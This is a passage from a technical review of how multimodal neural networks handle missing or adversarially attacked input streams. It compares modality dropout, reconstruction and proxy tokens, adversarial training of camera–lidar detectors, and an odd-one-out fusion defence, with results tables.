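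Ma and colleagues then tried to fix this by training with text in only 30 per cent of the examples, to match the test. Accuracy on Food-101 fell further, to 44.3 per cent. Their table lists 65.9 for an "image only" model, but that is also the fully trained network's score when tested with 30 per cent of the text, and elsewhere the paper gives the image-only score as 71.5. The new result is below both figures. On the other two tasks, this training did beat the image-only scores given elsewhere in the paper, with 40.4 against 35.0 for predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries (the MM-IMDb dataset) and 59.7 against 56.3 for detecting hateful memes.

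In this experiment, 70 per cent of the text was missing, compared with 10 per cent in ModDrop-style modality dropout. If the same examples lacked text throughout training, the network also had far fewer texts to learn from, whereas a random mask hides a stream only temporarily. The result is therefore stronger evidence against naive training on incomplete data than against a well-tuned mask.

The alternative that Ma and colleagues propose trains one transformer to give three answers:

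loss = λ₁ × (loss from image only) + λ₂ × (loss from text only) + λ₃ × (loss from both)

Each answer has its own classification token, a vector that combines information from the other tokens and is used to make the final decision. Attention masks prevent the image-only token from using text and the text-only token from using the image. The network therefore trains on each case with every example, without removing any training text.

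They also search for the best layer at which to begin fusion. The algorithm alternates between updating the network on training data and adjusting the fusion layer on validation data. The best layer varied by dataset. With 30 per cent of the text, fusing at the last layer instead of the first raised the score on Food-101 from 65.9 to 69.1 but lowered it on the memes from 60.2 to 57.8.

The complete method scored 77.5 on Food-101 with 30 per cent of the text and 73.3 with 10 per cent. A system with two ordinary networks that runs the image-only one whenever text is missing would be right in 0.7 × 71.5 + 0.3 × 91.9 = 77.6 per cent of cases with 30 per cent of the text, and in 73.5 per cent with 10 per cent. The new method is therefore almost exactly as accurate as switching between two networks. Using one network is convenient and saves memory, but it doesn't extract anything from the photographs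 that the image-only network missed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, saying that multi-task training can only ensure a result no worse than the single-stream one, which may not be enough for driving.

The gain also depended on combining the parts of the method. On film genres with 10 per cent of the text, the ordinary network scored 23.1. Training on the three answers alone scored 22.6, the search alone 17.3, and the two together 37.3. Without the attention masks, the score fell back to 23.0.

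Later work has tried to design networks that prevent the dependence between streams. *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities* (2024) describes a network with a single branch for all streams, which did better than single-stream models even when one stream was missing from over 90 per cent of the test examples. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) describes a network that separates features shared between streams from those specific to one stream. When a stream was replaced with zeros half the time, without retraining, this network lost 2.9 points of AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), while ordinary late fusion lost 4.7.

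### Predicting the missing features

Reconstructing a missing stream gives the fusion step a more useful input than zeros. In the linear example, the model puts a weight of 1 on the camera's private feature, 3 on the lidar's, and 2 on each stream's copy of the shared feature. Replacing the lidar with zeros gives a squared error of 13, with 9 from the lost private feature and 4 from the lost copy of the shared one. The camera still carries the shared feature, so reconstruction can restore the lidar's copy and reduce the error to 9, the same as the best camera-only model. Unlike a higher dropout rate, reconstruction does this without changing the weights used on clean data.

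No reconstruction can do better than 9 in this example, because the lidar's private feature is unrelated to anything in the camera image. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction for such a feature is its average. Reconstruction can bring a fusion network up to the leave-out baseline by using redundant information, but can't recover complementary information.

Reza and colleagues' cross-modal proxy tokens apply this idea to transformers. Take a film poster and a plot summary. The method has one pretrained encoder for each stream, and both encoders process two extra tokens alongside the ordinary ones:

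- The class token gathers evidence from its own stream and summarises it. The image encoder's class token summarises the poster.
- The proxy token also gathers evidence from its own stream, but learns to predict the other stream's class token. The text encoder's proxy token is a guess, based on the plot, at how the image encoder would summarise the poster.

Whenever a training example is complete, the true class token is available to check the guess. The alignment loss is the mean squared difference between the text encoder's proxy and the image's class token, plus the same difference in the other direction. The total loss is

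(classification loss) + 0.20 × (alignment loss)

Reza and colleagues chose a factor of 0.20 for the alignment loss because it balanced performance on complete data with performance when data is missing. In principle, the loss can fall because the proxies improve, but it can also fall because the class tokens become easier to predict, in which case they could lose information specific to each stream.

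The pretrained encoders stay fixed apart from small additions called low-rank adapters. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large, fixed weight matrix. Reza and colleagues use the thinnest possible matrices, one column multiplied by one row. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, this means training 1,536 parameters instead of nearly 590,000.

The network fuses the streams by adding two vectors, which it selects by a fixed rule. If both streams are available, it adds their class tokens. If the poster is missing, it adds the text's class token and the text's proxy for the poster. Modality dropout during training exposes the classifier to all these cases.

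Reza and colleagues trained and tested the method at the same missing rates. On Food-101, with every image but only 30 per cent of the text, it scored 80.37 per cent, compared with 78.81 for the best earlier method. On film genres the lead was larger, at 52.61 to 43.21. They also removed one stream entirely at test time:

| Dataset | Both streams | First stream only | Second stream only |
|---|---|---|---|
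| Food-101 (image, text) | 94.47 | 75.66 | 85.31 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (sound, video) | 91.21 | 68.27 | 85.77 |
| CREMA-D (sound, video) | 88.84 | 67.20 | 76.21 |

Fusion can fail badly when a stream is missing. FiLM, one of the older methods in the comparison, fell from 87.21 per cent on Food-101 to 4.68 per cent without the text.

However, the proxy tokens may not account for all of the improvement. On Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of video clips of human actions, the method beats its strongest rival by 20 points when both streams are present. The fusion rule doesn't use the proxies in that case, so most of this lead probably comes from the pretrained encoders. A fairer test would use the same encoders throughout and compare proxies with zeros, and with each encoder trained alone.

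*Missing-by-Design* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges sentiment from text, voice and face, with a separate generator network to rebuild the features of each stream when it is missing. Each generator takes the features of the available streams and a learned vector of 128 numbers that describes the missing kind of stream in general. If the voice is missing, for example, the generator uses the words and face to estimate the features of that particular recording, and the learned vector to supply what voices have in common. Training minimises the squared difference between generated and real features. Fu and colleagues report strong performance with incomplete inputs, but their main purpose is privacy. A user may ask a company to remove the influence of their voice data from a trained model, and the system's "deletion certificate" documents that removal but does not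 guarantee protection against attacks.

*AffectVerse* offers some evidence that the reconstruction loss itself matters. It uses "belief tokens" to represent what the network infers from partial evidence, and trains them with an additional loss for reconstructing the missing content. Without this loss, the tokens were little better than their random starting values, and performance fell by 2.57 per cent.

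### From a missing stream to a malicious one

Modality dropout and reconstruction both benefit because the system can usually detect that a stream is missing, and the replacement is always the same. An attacked stream usually isn't detected as missing, and its content varies with the attack. If an attacker alters the film poster, the image file still arrives, so the proxy-token rule treats both streams as available. It adds the altered poster's class token to the text's class token instead of replacing it with the proxy.

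Dropout training has a related gap because it doesn't include attacked inputs. For an image x₁ and a text x₂, it trains the network on the complete pair (x₁, x₂) and the incomplete pairs (0, x₂) and (x₁, 0). The attacked pair is (x₁ + δ, x₂), where δ can take an enormous number of forms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can raise or lower each one. Handling a blank image well is little evidence that the network will handle any of these changes, especially since the altered image looks almost identical to a real one, which the network has learned to use.

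In the linear example, dropout can increase the damage from an attack. When the shared weight is split evenly, an attack of size ε on the camera shifts the prediction by 3ε. Dropout at 10 per cent raises the camera's shared weight from 2 to 2.12 and the shift to 3.12ε, and at 30 per cent the shift is 3.55ε. Dropout still helps a badly unbalanced model. If all the shared weight were on the lidar, an attack there would shift the prediction by 7ε, and dropout at 10 per cent would reduce this to 5.12ε by spreading the weight. Any protection comes from this better balance, because the network never learns to ignore an altered stream.

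There appears to be no published test of plain modality dropout or proxy tokens against PGD. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on modality preference compares missing and attacked streams on Kinetics-Sounds. For the attacks on one stream they used PGD with a limit of 1.0 on the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes). The table gives accuracy in per cent:

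| Training method | Both intact | Sound missing | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 |

Gradient Blending adds a separate loss for each stream, much like the method of Ma and colleagues. It raised accuracy by 20 points when the sound was missing but by less than 5 when the sound was under attack. Adversarial training added 26 points under attack and only 3 with the sound missing. These results suggest that training for one kind of robustness does little for the other.

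Yang and colleagues' method, CRMT, improved both. It first trains the network to give the right answer a larger lead in whichever stream is weaker, then freezes the encoders and adjusts the weight on each stream to increase the size of attack that the network is guaranteed to withstand. But it doesn't always help much when a stream is missing. On Food-101 without text, an ordinary network scored 5.0 per cent and CRMT scored 7.6.

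Removing a stream can reduce accuracy more than attacking it. For the ordinary network on Kinetics-Sounds, removing the picture reduced accuracy to 48.0 per cent, while attacking the picture reduced it only to 61.6 per cent. The network depended mainly on sound, and an attack of this size left most of the information in the picture intact.

Yang and colleagues also ran PGD against two methods designed for missing streams, altering sound and picture together with a limit of 0.5. Their version of Ma and colleagues' multi-task training scored 34.5 per cent, and UME-MMA, which combines single-stream models and adapts them to missing data, scored 31.3. Both beat ordinary training, which scored 26.8, but adversarial training reached 50.7. Although UME-MMA did slightly worse than multi-task training under attack, it did much better when the sound was missing, scoring 46.7 per cent against 29.9.

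If a detector recognised the attacked sound and replaced it with silence, the CRMT network's accuracy would rise from 32.7 to 59.1 per cent. The ordinary network's accuracy would rise only from 11.0 to 23.0 per cent, because it performs so poorly without sound. Training for missing streams therefore helps against attacks, but only when combined with a way to identify the bad stream. If the detector discarded intact sound by mistake, the CRMT network's accuracy would fall from 75.8 to 59.1 per cent.

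With only two streams, reconstruction could reveal a mismatch but not which stream caused it. The system could compare the image's actual class token with the one predicted from the text and treat a large difference as suspicious, but an altered image would also spoil the prediction of the text, so both comparisons would show a large difference. An adaptive attacker could also search for changes that mislead the classifier while keeping the difference small. In their 2022 paper on single-source attacks, Yang and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had tested only faults such as missing or blurred streams. They proposed training a network to check directly whether the features from different streams correspond, and basing the fusion on the result.

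## Adversarial training of camera–lidar detectors

Adversarial training helped on the Kinetics-Sounds clips, but it has worked less well on camera–lidar detectors. Many of the detectors that Wang and colleagues adversarially trained became less robust, in some cases even to the kind of attack used in training.

### The detectors and the attacks

The project began with a simpler task, deciding whether there was a car in the lane within 20 metres. In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) trained networks to do this using 306 training scenes from KITTI. Attacks on the image often fooled the fusion networks, but shifting the lidar points on the car never did. The same shifts fooled a lidar-only network, so the attack method worked. Blanking out each sensor in turn showed that the fusion networks relied mainly on the camera.

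In that study, attacking both sensors succeeded less often than attacking the camera alone under the same limits. A worst-case attack on both would succeed at least as often, so the search must have missed stronger attacks.

The version published in 2022, with Ayan Chakrabarti as a fourth author, replaced the yes-or-no task with object detection. Its main detector is YOLOv4, which draws two-dimensional boxes on the camera image in a single pass. Wang and colleagues turned the lidar points into a depth map by projecting them onto the image and giving each empty pixel the depth of the nearest measured one. They built four versions of the detector: one with early fusion, one that joins the features of two encoders (which they call "late" fusion), one with only the camera and one with only the depth map. They trained and tested these on Waymo's public driving data, then repeated the experiments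 on KITTI. They also ran part of the study on AVOD, the three-dimensional detector that Kim and Ghosh used.

The attacker changes colours in the image or moves lidar points, and the software rebuilds the depth map after each move. A whole-input attack can alter every pixel or every point. A car-box attack can alter only what is inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do by painting a car or placing an object on it. Three choices of sensor (camera, lidar or both) and two choices of region give six ways to train a fusion detector.

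### Fusion before any training on attacks

On unaltered Waymo data, late fusion had a mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over object classes) of 0.350, slightly below early fusion (0.361) but above camera only (0.322) and lidar only (0.238). The fusion detectors also generally scored higher than the camera-only detector when the image was attacked, and higher than the lidar-only detector when the lidar was attacked.

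This is the same-attack baseline. Wang and colleagues plot mAP against attack size. On these plots, the leave-out baseline would be a flat line at 0.238 for image attacks and 0.322 for lidar attacks.

The ranking of the two fusion designs was less consistent. Late fusion was more robust in the 2020 study, but early fusion was more robust in the later one, at least before adversarial training. The two studies used different tasks, networks and data, so neither result is a good reason to choose one design over the other.

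### Training against one sensor

Training on whole-image attacks cut the early-fusion detector's score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200, a loss of 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues show one example where the late-fusion detector, after the same training, draws a far too large box around a car. The box is safe in that it contains the car, but a planner can't use it to tell where the car ends. It also counts as an error if it overlaps too little with the true box.

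The training did not make up for this loss with better robustness to image attacks. After whole-image training, the fusion detectors usually did worse under attack than those that had never trained on attacks. The same kind of training did make the camera-only detector more robust to small image attacks, so something about fusion keeps it from working.

Training on lidar attacks clearly improved early fusion's robustness to attacks on the whole point cloud. But when the attacker could move only the points inside car boxes, the detector with ordinary training was more robust than every adversarially trained version, and training on whole-cloud attacks reduced robustness the most.

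Wang and colleagues then tested each detector against attacks on the sensor not attacked in its training. Training on whole-image attacks caused what they call dramatic losses under lidar attacks, while training on image attacks confined to car boxes caused smaller losses. Training on lidar attacks usually lowered scores under image attacks too, but by less. The exception was late fusion trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which stayed as robust to image attacks as before.

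Kim and Ghosh's linear classifier example may explain this harm to the other sensor. When the shared weight is split evenly, attacks cause damage of 3 through the camera and 5 through the lidar. Training only against camera attacks moves all the shared weight to the lidar, which reduces the camera damage to 1 but raises the lidar damage to 7.

The linear model can't explain the rest. In it, training against camera attacks always helps against those attacks and never lowers performance on clean data, but neither was true on Waymo. Much of the harm to the other sensor may have nothing to do with a shift in reliance. A detector that scores 0.200 on clean data can't score higher under the worst attack, so it would score lower than an ordinary early-fusion detector that had lost 44 per cent of its score to an attack. Blanking out each sensor before and after training, as in the 2020 study, would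 help to distinguish a shift in reliance from a general loss of quality.

Several adversarially trained fusion detectors score lower even on clean data than a detector that uses only the unattacked sensor. After training on whole-image attacks, early fusion scores at most 0.200 under image attacks, while the lidar-only detector scores 0.238 regardless of the image. After training on whole-cloud lidar attacks, early fusion scores 0.301 on clean data and late fusion scores 0.295, both below the camera-only detector's 0.322. An engineer who knew which sensor was at risk would have done better to use the other sensor alone than to train any of these three detectors. After training on car-box lidar attacks, the clean scores are 0.338 for early fusion and 0.331 for late fusion, so a small drop under attack would put either below the camera-only detector.

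### Training against both sensors

Wang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, attacking both sensors during training, and found that it helped only a little. Under whole-input attacks on the image or the lidar, the jointly trained early-fusion detectors beat the one with ordinary training, though Wang and colleagues describe the margin as not especially striking. Late fusion did worse under image attacks with joint training than with ordinary training. Joint training made every detector more robust to attacks on the whole point cloud but less robust to lidar attacks inside car boxes.

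The linear classifier gives no reason to expect more, since joint training doesn't favour any split of its shared weight. A weak search for attacks may also have contributed. If attacks on both sensors are hard to find, as the 2020 result suggests, then the attacks used in training are weaker than the worst case.

### Why car-box attacks made better training data

Among the jointly trained detectors, those trained only on car-box attacks were almost always more robust, even when the test attack covered the whole input. This is surprising, since one would normally expect training on the same attack used in the test to work best.

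Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the attack. When every pixel may change, the detector has to cope with altered sky, road and buildings, and it becomes too conservative in all its detections. This fits a finding from the 2020 study that moving only the background points fooled the lidar-only network almost as often as moving all of them, so the network was using the surroundings as well as the car. Training that makes the surroundings unreliable removes that information.

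The experiments only partly test this explanation. They show that the region matters, but a car-box attack is also weaker than a whole-input attack because it changes far fewer values. Training on attacks that cover a patch of background the same size as the car box would separate the effect of location from the effect of strength.

The clean scores on KITTI show the same advantage for car boxes in every pairing:

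| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, car boxes | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, car boxes | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both, car boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Joint training on car boxes lowers clean accuracy the least in all three columns. Whole-image training lowers early fusion's clean accuracy by 14 per cent here, much less than on Waymo.

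However, training on lidar attacks alone looks no better on KITTI. The camera-only detector scored 0.441 there, higher than all four YOLO fusion detectors trained this way.

### How much weight the results can bear

The attack tests used 202 images from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. These samples are large enough to show a fall from 0.361 to 0.200, but small gaps between curves could be due to chance, including some of those that favour joint training. The broad pattern is more reliable because most of it recurred on KITTI. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that the data set was not the cause.

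In AVOD, training against attacks on one sensor also made the detector less robust to attacks on the other, but it slightly improved robustness to attacks on the trained sensor instead of reducing it. AVOD was more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar than on the camera, the reverse of the networks in the 2020 study. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because AVOD's bird's-eye-view map preserves every shifted point, whereas projecting the points and filling the gaps smooths out some of the shifts in a depth map. This is plausible but untested, because AVOD differs from YOLOv4 in many other ways.

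The training method is a larger concern. To save time, Wang and colleagues used fast adversarial training, which computes each attack in a single step and finishes in 25 passes through the data. Mądry and colleagues had found that a network can learn to resist single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step ones. Wang and colleagues saw no gain in robustness from a slower learning schedule, but a slower schedule doesn't make the training attacks stronger. Training on full PGD attacks might give better results, but it would take much more computation.

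They also trained the Waymo detectors from scratch, without pretraining on a larger image collection. The KITTI detectors started from the Waymo weights, which may partly explain why they lost less clean accuracy. The harm they found might therefore be smaller in a detector with extensive pretraining.

Transfer attacks gave a misleadingly good result. Wang and colleagues trained the camera-only and early-fusion detectors on whole-image attacks, then computed image changes on the camera-only detector and applied them to the early-fusion one. The training clearly improved robustness in this test, but it usually failed against direct attacks.

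### One object on the roof

Adversarial training did much better in a study with a narrower attack. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, designed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the car from MMF, a camera–lidar detector. The attacker chooses one shape and one surface pattern and must use them on every car in every scene. The simulated object always appears to both sensors, but Tu and colleagues could optimise it against the lidar branch alone, the camera branch alone, or both. An attack succeeds if it hides a car that the detector had found before, or creates a detection where there is nothing. These are the success rates in per cent (XENITH is a larger data set recorded in North American cities):

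| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.23 | 32.60 |
| Fusion | Nothing (random object) | 7.64 | 9.17 |
| Fusion | Lidar | 10.11 | 15.33 |
| Fusion | Camera | 28.43 | 49.59 |
| Fusion | Both | 34.68 | 49.76 |

Adding the camera more than halved the success rate of objects designed to fool the lidar, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that fusion is more robust to the same attack. But the camera was also an easier target. On XENITH, an object designed for the camera branch fooled the fusion detector about half the time, while the best attack on the lidar-only detector succeeded about a third of the time.

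Tu and colleagues then trained the fusion detector on the object. Designing a new object for each training step would have taken far too long, so they kept one and improved it five times for every update to the detector. The attack's success rate on XENITH fell from 49.76 to 14.97 per cent, while average precision on clean data fell by only about half a point from 84.64. Adding layers that smooth the image features lowered the success rate further, to 10.82 per cent.

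As in Wang and colleagues' joint training on car boxes, the attack affects both sensors and stays in a small region. The result here is far better, probably because the attacker has much less freedom. The same object has to work everywhere, so the detector needs to learn about only one kind of disturbance. Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to other kinds.

Even in this narrow setting, the training worked less well against false detections. With the smoothing layers, the rate of hidden cars fell from 43.15 to 3.57 per cent, but the rate of false detections fell only from 11.77 to 7.53. Many of the false detections were far behind the object. MMF gives each lidar point the image features of the pixel it falls on, and a distant point can fall on a pixel that shows the rooftop object. A small misalignment is enough to cause this, and misalignments are common because the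 lidar sweeps continuously while the camera captures the whole scene at once. Tu and colleagues therefore think the fusion step needs to reason better about geometry and timing, which more training on attacks would not provide.

### Detectors since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the central experiment, which is to train a modern camera–lidar detector against attacks on one sensor and test it against attacks on the other. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues list Wang and colleagues' paper as the only example of adversarial training among defences for systems that combine sensors. Newer work has mostly tested detectors that use one kind of sensor and convert its data into a bird's-eye view of the road.

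Two studies of camera-only detectors support the finding that the choice of training attack matters. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a car-surface pattern that reduced BEVFormer-base's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of camouflaged cars restored the score to 0.615. The score of a second model, CVT, fell from 0.609 to 0.307 and recovered to 0.567. As with the rooftop object, the training and test attacks were the same kind.

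*SABER* (2025) tested the detector BEVDet against a different attack from the one used in training. The researchers replaced a tenth of the training data with PGD examples, then placed an adversarial object in the scene. The detector's scores still dropped substantially. They had designed the object against the ordinary version of BEVDet, so this was a transfer attack. An attack computed on the adversarially trained detector would probably have done more damage.

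Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that recent lidar-only detectors are more accurate than their predecessors but just as vulnerable. They argue that benchmarks should reward robustness as well as accuracy. Some researchers are looking for alternatives to retraining the whole detector. *RESBev* (2026) adds a protective module to an existing bird's-eye-view model, and Yang and colleagues focus on the fusion step to avoid the drawbacks of end-to-end adversarial training.

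The most relevant recent evidence comes from *AdvMTO* (2026), which attacked BEVFusion and DeepInteraction one sensor at a time, without training either model to resist. The more vulnerable sensor differed between the two models, as it had between AVOD and the early YOLO-style networks. A designer who plans to train against attacks on a single sensor would therefore need to attack their detector first to find out which sensor to choose, then check how the training affected robustness to attacks on the other.

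## Three-stream networks that learn to find the odd one out

A disagreement between two streams doesn't show which one is wrong, but with a third stream, agreement between the two intact ones can identify the bad one. Yang and colleagues built a defence on this idea in their paper on single-source attacks, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. They also found that ordinary three-stream networks don't get this protection automatically.

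### Why averaging doesn't outvote an attacker

Suppose each of three streams produces a margin, its score for the right answer minus its score for some wrong answer. Two clean streams have margins of +2, and an attacker pushes the third to −10. The average is (2 + 2 − 10)/3 = −2, so a network that averages the margins gives the wrong answer even though two streams favour the right one. The median is +2, which still favours the right answer.

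In an average, a stream's influence grows with the size of its score, whereas a vote would count each stream once. Ordinary training sets no upper limit on the size of a score, and the attacker in this example only has to push one margin below −4. The median is safer because it always lies between the two clean values, however extreme the third is.

But a median wastes information when one clean stream is more informative than the other. Suppose the sound makes the answer obvious, with a margin of +6, while the picture is slightly misleading, at −1. If the attacker pushes the third stream to −10, the median is −1, which is wrong, while an average of the two clean streams would be +2.5, which is right. Combining streams matters in practice because on one of the tasks below, naming the action in a kitchen video, no stream alone is right more than 19 per cent of the time. A good defence therefore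 has to identify the clean streams and combine them.

Averaging works better with more clean streams. In a side experiment on short clips of human actions, Yang and colleagues treated several frames of a clip as separate streams and attacked one of them. A late-fusion network that averaged its outputs for each frame was right 46.9 per cent of the time with two frames, 62.0 per cent with three and 67.0 per cent with five. An early-fusion network that joined the frames first never exceeded 22.5 per cent. On clean frames, both networks scored around 70 per cent.

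They attribute this to the attacked frame distorting the features of the clean frames in early fusion, and they designed their defence for middle and late fusion. The advantage of later fusion may depend on the task, since Wang and colleagues found that early fusion was more robust in camera–lidar detectors before adversarial training.

### How undefended networks fail

Yang and colleagues used three tasks, each with three streams:

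- EPIC-Kitchens contains 39,596 video clips filmed from the cook's point of view. The network names the action as a verb and a noun, using the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves.
- KITTI supplies street scenes. The network draws two-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using a camera image, a lidar depth map, and a second depth map estimated from a stereo pair of images.
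- CMU-MOSI contains filmed opinions about movies. The network judges whether the speaker is positive or negative from the words, the voice and the video.

Each attack used ten steps of PGD on a single stream. The attacker could change each value in the EPIC-Kitchens frames or optical flow by at most 8/256 of its range, and each value in the KITTI streams by at most 16/256. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

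These scores are for a network that concatenates the features from its three encoders and was trained only on clean data. The columns for attacked streams follow the order given in the first column.

| Task (streams) | Clean | First attacked | Second attacked | Third attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens verbs (frames, flow, sound) | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| KITTI cars (camera, lidar, stereo) | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
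| CMU-MOSI, positive or negative (text, voice, video) | 79.8 | 39.5 | 56.9 | 51.2 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on CMU-MOSI, so the network did worse than chance after one word in each sentence was changed. On EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage over a single-stream model under the same attack.

A network that averaged the outputs of three single-stream models did no better, scoring 0.3 per cent on verbs when the attacker altered the frames. However, the right verb was still among its top five guesses 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.9 per cent on clean data. As in the averaging example, the clean streams kept the right verb near the top, but the altered frames gave a wrong verb a higher score.

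The attacker didn't need to know how the network combined its streams. In a transfer test, Yang and colleagues trained a single-stream classifier on top of a pretrained encoder, computed the attack on that classifier and applied it to the fusion network. Verb accuracy for the concatenation network fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. This attacker did have access to an encoder, and the attack may be harder without one. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that sound-only attacks on recent three-stream models still worked in simulated room acoustics, but transferred poorly between models and encoders.

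Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first empirical study of single-source attacks, which isn't quite right. Wang and colleagues had published their first attacks on camera–lidar networks in 2020. In the same year, *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* reported FGSM and PGD attacks on fusion models and concluded that better clean accuracy doesn't necessarily bring better robustness. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, describe a similar failure in multimodal language models, where a confident error in one stream overrides the evidence from the rest.

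### How the defence works

The defence starts from a fusion network that already works on clean data. Yang and colleagues freeze its encoders and add two new parts.

The odd-one-out network receives the features from all the encoders and outputs probabilities that add up to 1. With three streams there are four probabilities: one for each stream being the altered one, and one for no stream being altered. With k streams there are k + 1.

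The new fusion layer contains four small networks, or branches. In the KITTI detector, branch 1 combines lidar and stereo and never receives the camera's features. Branch 2 leaves out the lidar, branch 3 leaves out the stereo depth, and branch 4 uses everything. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

Here e₁ is the output of branch 1, o₁ is the probability that the camera is the altered stream, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other branches and streams. If the odd-one-out network sets o₁ to 1, the camera's features don't enter the sum.

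If it is less certain, the altered features affect the result through the other three branches. Suppose for simplicity that each branch outputs a margin, and that branch 1 gives +4 while the other three give −10. If o₁ is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = +2.6, which is right. If o₁ is 0.6, the result is 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, which is wrong, even though the network correctly identified the camera as the most likely problem. In this example, o₁ has to exceed about 0.71 for the result to be right.

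When the features keep their positions in the image or in time, the odd-one-out network makes a separate prediction at each position, so it can exclude the camera in one part of a street scene and use it in another.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a clean example and compute its features.
2. Record the detection loss, −log(probability that nothing is altered), and the ordinary loss on the task.
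3. For each stream in turn, search for the most damaging change to that stream, given the whole network including the new parts.
4. For each altered version, record −log(probability that this stream is the altered one) and the task loss.
5. Add up all the losses and update the odd-one-out network and the fusion part, leaving the encoders as they are.

Written out, the two losses are

detection loss = −log o₄(clean) − Σᵢ log oᵢ(stream i attacked)

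task loss = L(clean) + Σᵢ L(stream i attacked)

The detection loss trains the network to recognise the altered stream, and the task loss trains the branches to give the right answer from the other streams. The examples need no hand labelling for detection, because the training program itself alters the stream. Kim and Ghosh's TRAINSSN updated the network only on the version with the largest loss, whereas this method adds the losses for all the streams.

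This is adversarial training of the fusion step alone. It avoids retraining the encoders, but the saving in computing time is limited because the search for the most damaging change to the camera image still has to follow the gradient back through the camera's encoder at every step. The same search is also needed for each of the other streams.

### Results under adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues compared the method with two earlier fusion designs: Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer, and a gate that multiplies each stream's features by a learned weight that depends on the input. They trained both earlier designs on single-source attacks. All the attacks were adaptive.

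| Fusion method | KITTI cars: clean | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, clean training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Gate, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Leave-out model | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

| Fusion method | EPIC verbs: clean | Frames attacked | Flow attacked | Sound attacked |
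|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, clean training | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 61.2 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Gate, robust training | 60.9 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| Odd-one-out | 61.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Leave-out model | – | 55.8 | 50.0 | 53.9 |

The gains are large on both tasks. A single defended network scored 85.1 with the camera under attack and about the same with the lidar or stereo depth under attack, while no single leave-out model could do this well against all three attacks.

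The defended network still scored below the leave-out baseline in almost every comparison. One exception was cyclists with the lidar attacked, where it scored 85.8 against 85.3. With the camera attacked, its score for cars was also slightly below the 87.0 of a lidar-only detector. Yang and colleagues describe the method as within 20 per cent of the upper bound, which is true in percentage points, but some relative gaps are larger. For the complete action, verb and noun together, the defended network scored 16.8 with the frames attacked and the leave-out baseline 21.9, a shortfall of 23 per cent.

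Testing only with transfer attacks would have hidden most of the difference between the three defences. When Yang and colleagues altered the frames using a single-stream classifier, the latent ensemble layer scored 54.5 per cent on verbs, the gate 56.9 and the odd-one-out method 58.0. Under the adaptive attack, they scored 22.3, 26.0 and 48.0.

They also tried altering the features directly after the encoder, and pushing the network towards predicting a randomly chosen verb and noun. The odd-one-out method again did best, with verb accuracies of 53.6 and 45.1 per cent when they attacked the video frames, compared with 18.8 and 35.7 for the gate. However, the defended networks' scores on clean inputs differ from those in the main test, which suggests that Yang and colleagues retrained them for each kind of attack. If so, these results show that the training procedure works for several attacks,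 but not that a network trained on one attack resists another.

### Clean accuracy and full adversarial training

Clean accuracy fell less than in most of the adversarial training on camera–lidar detectors. On KITTI, it fell from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison over three splits of the validation data, the average for cars was 92.8 without the defence and 91.3 with it. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 2.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

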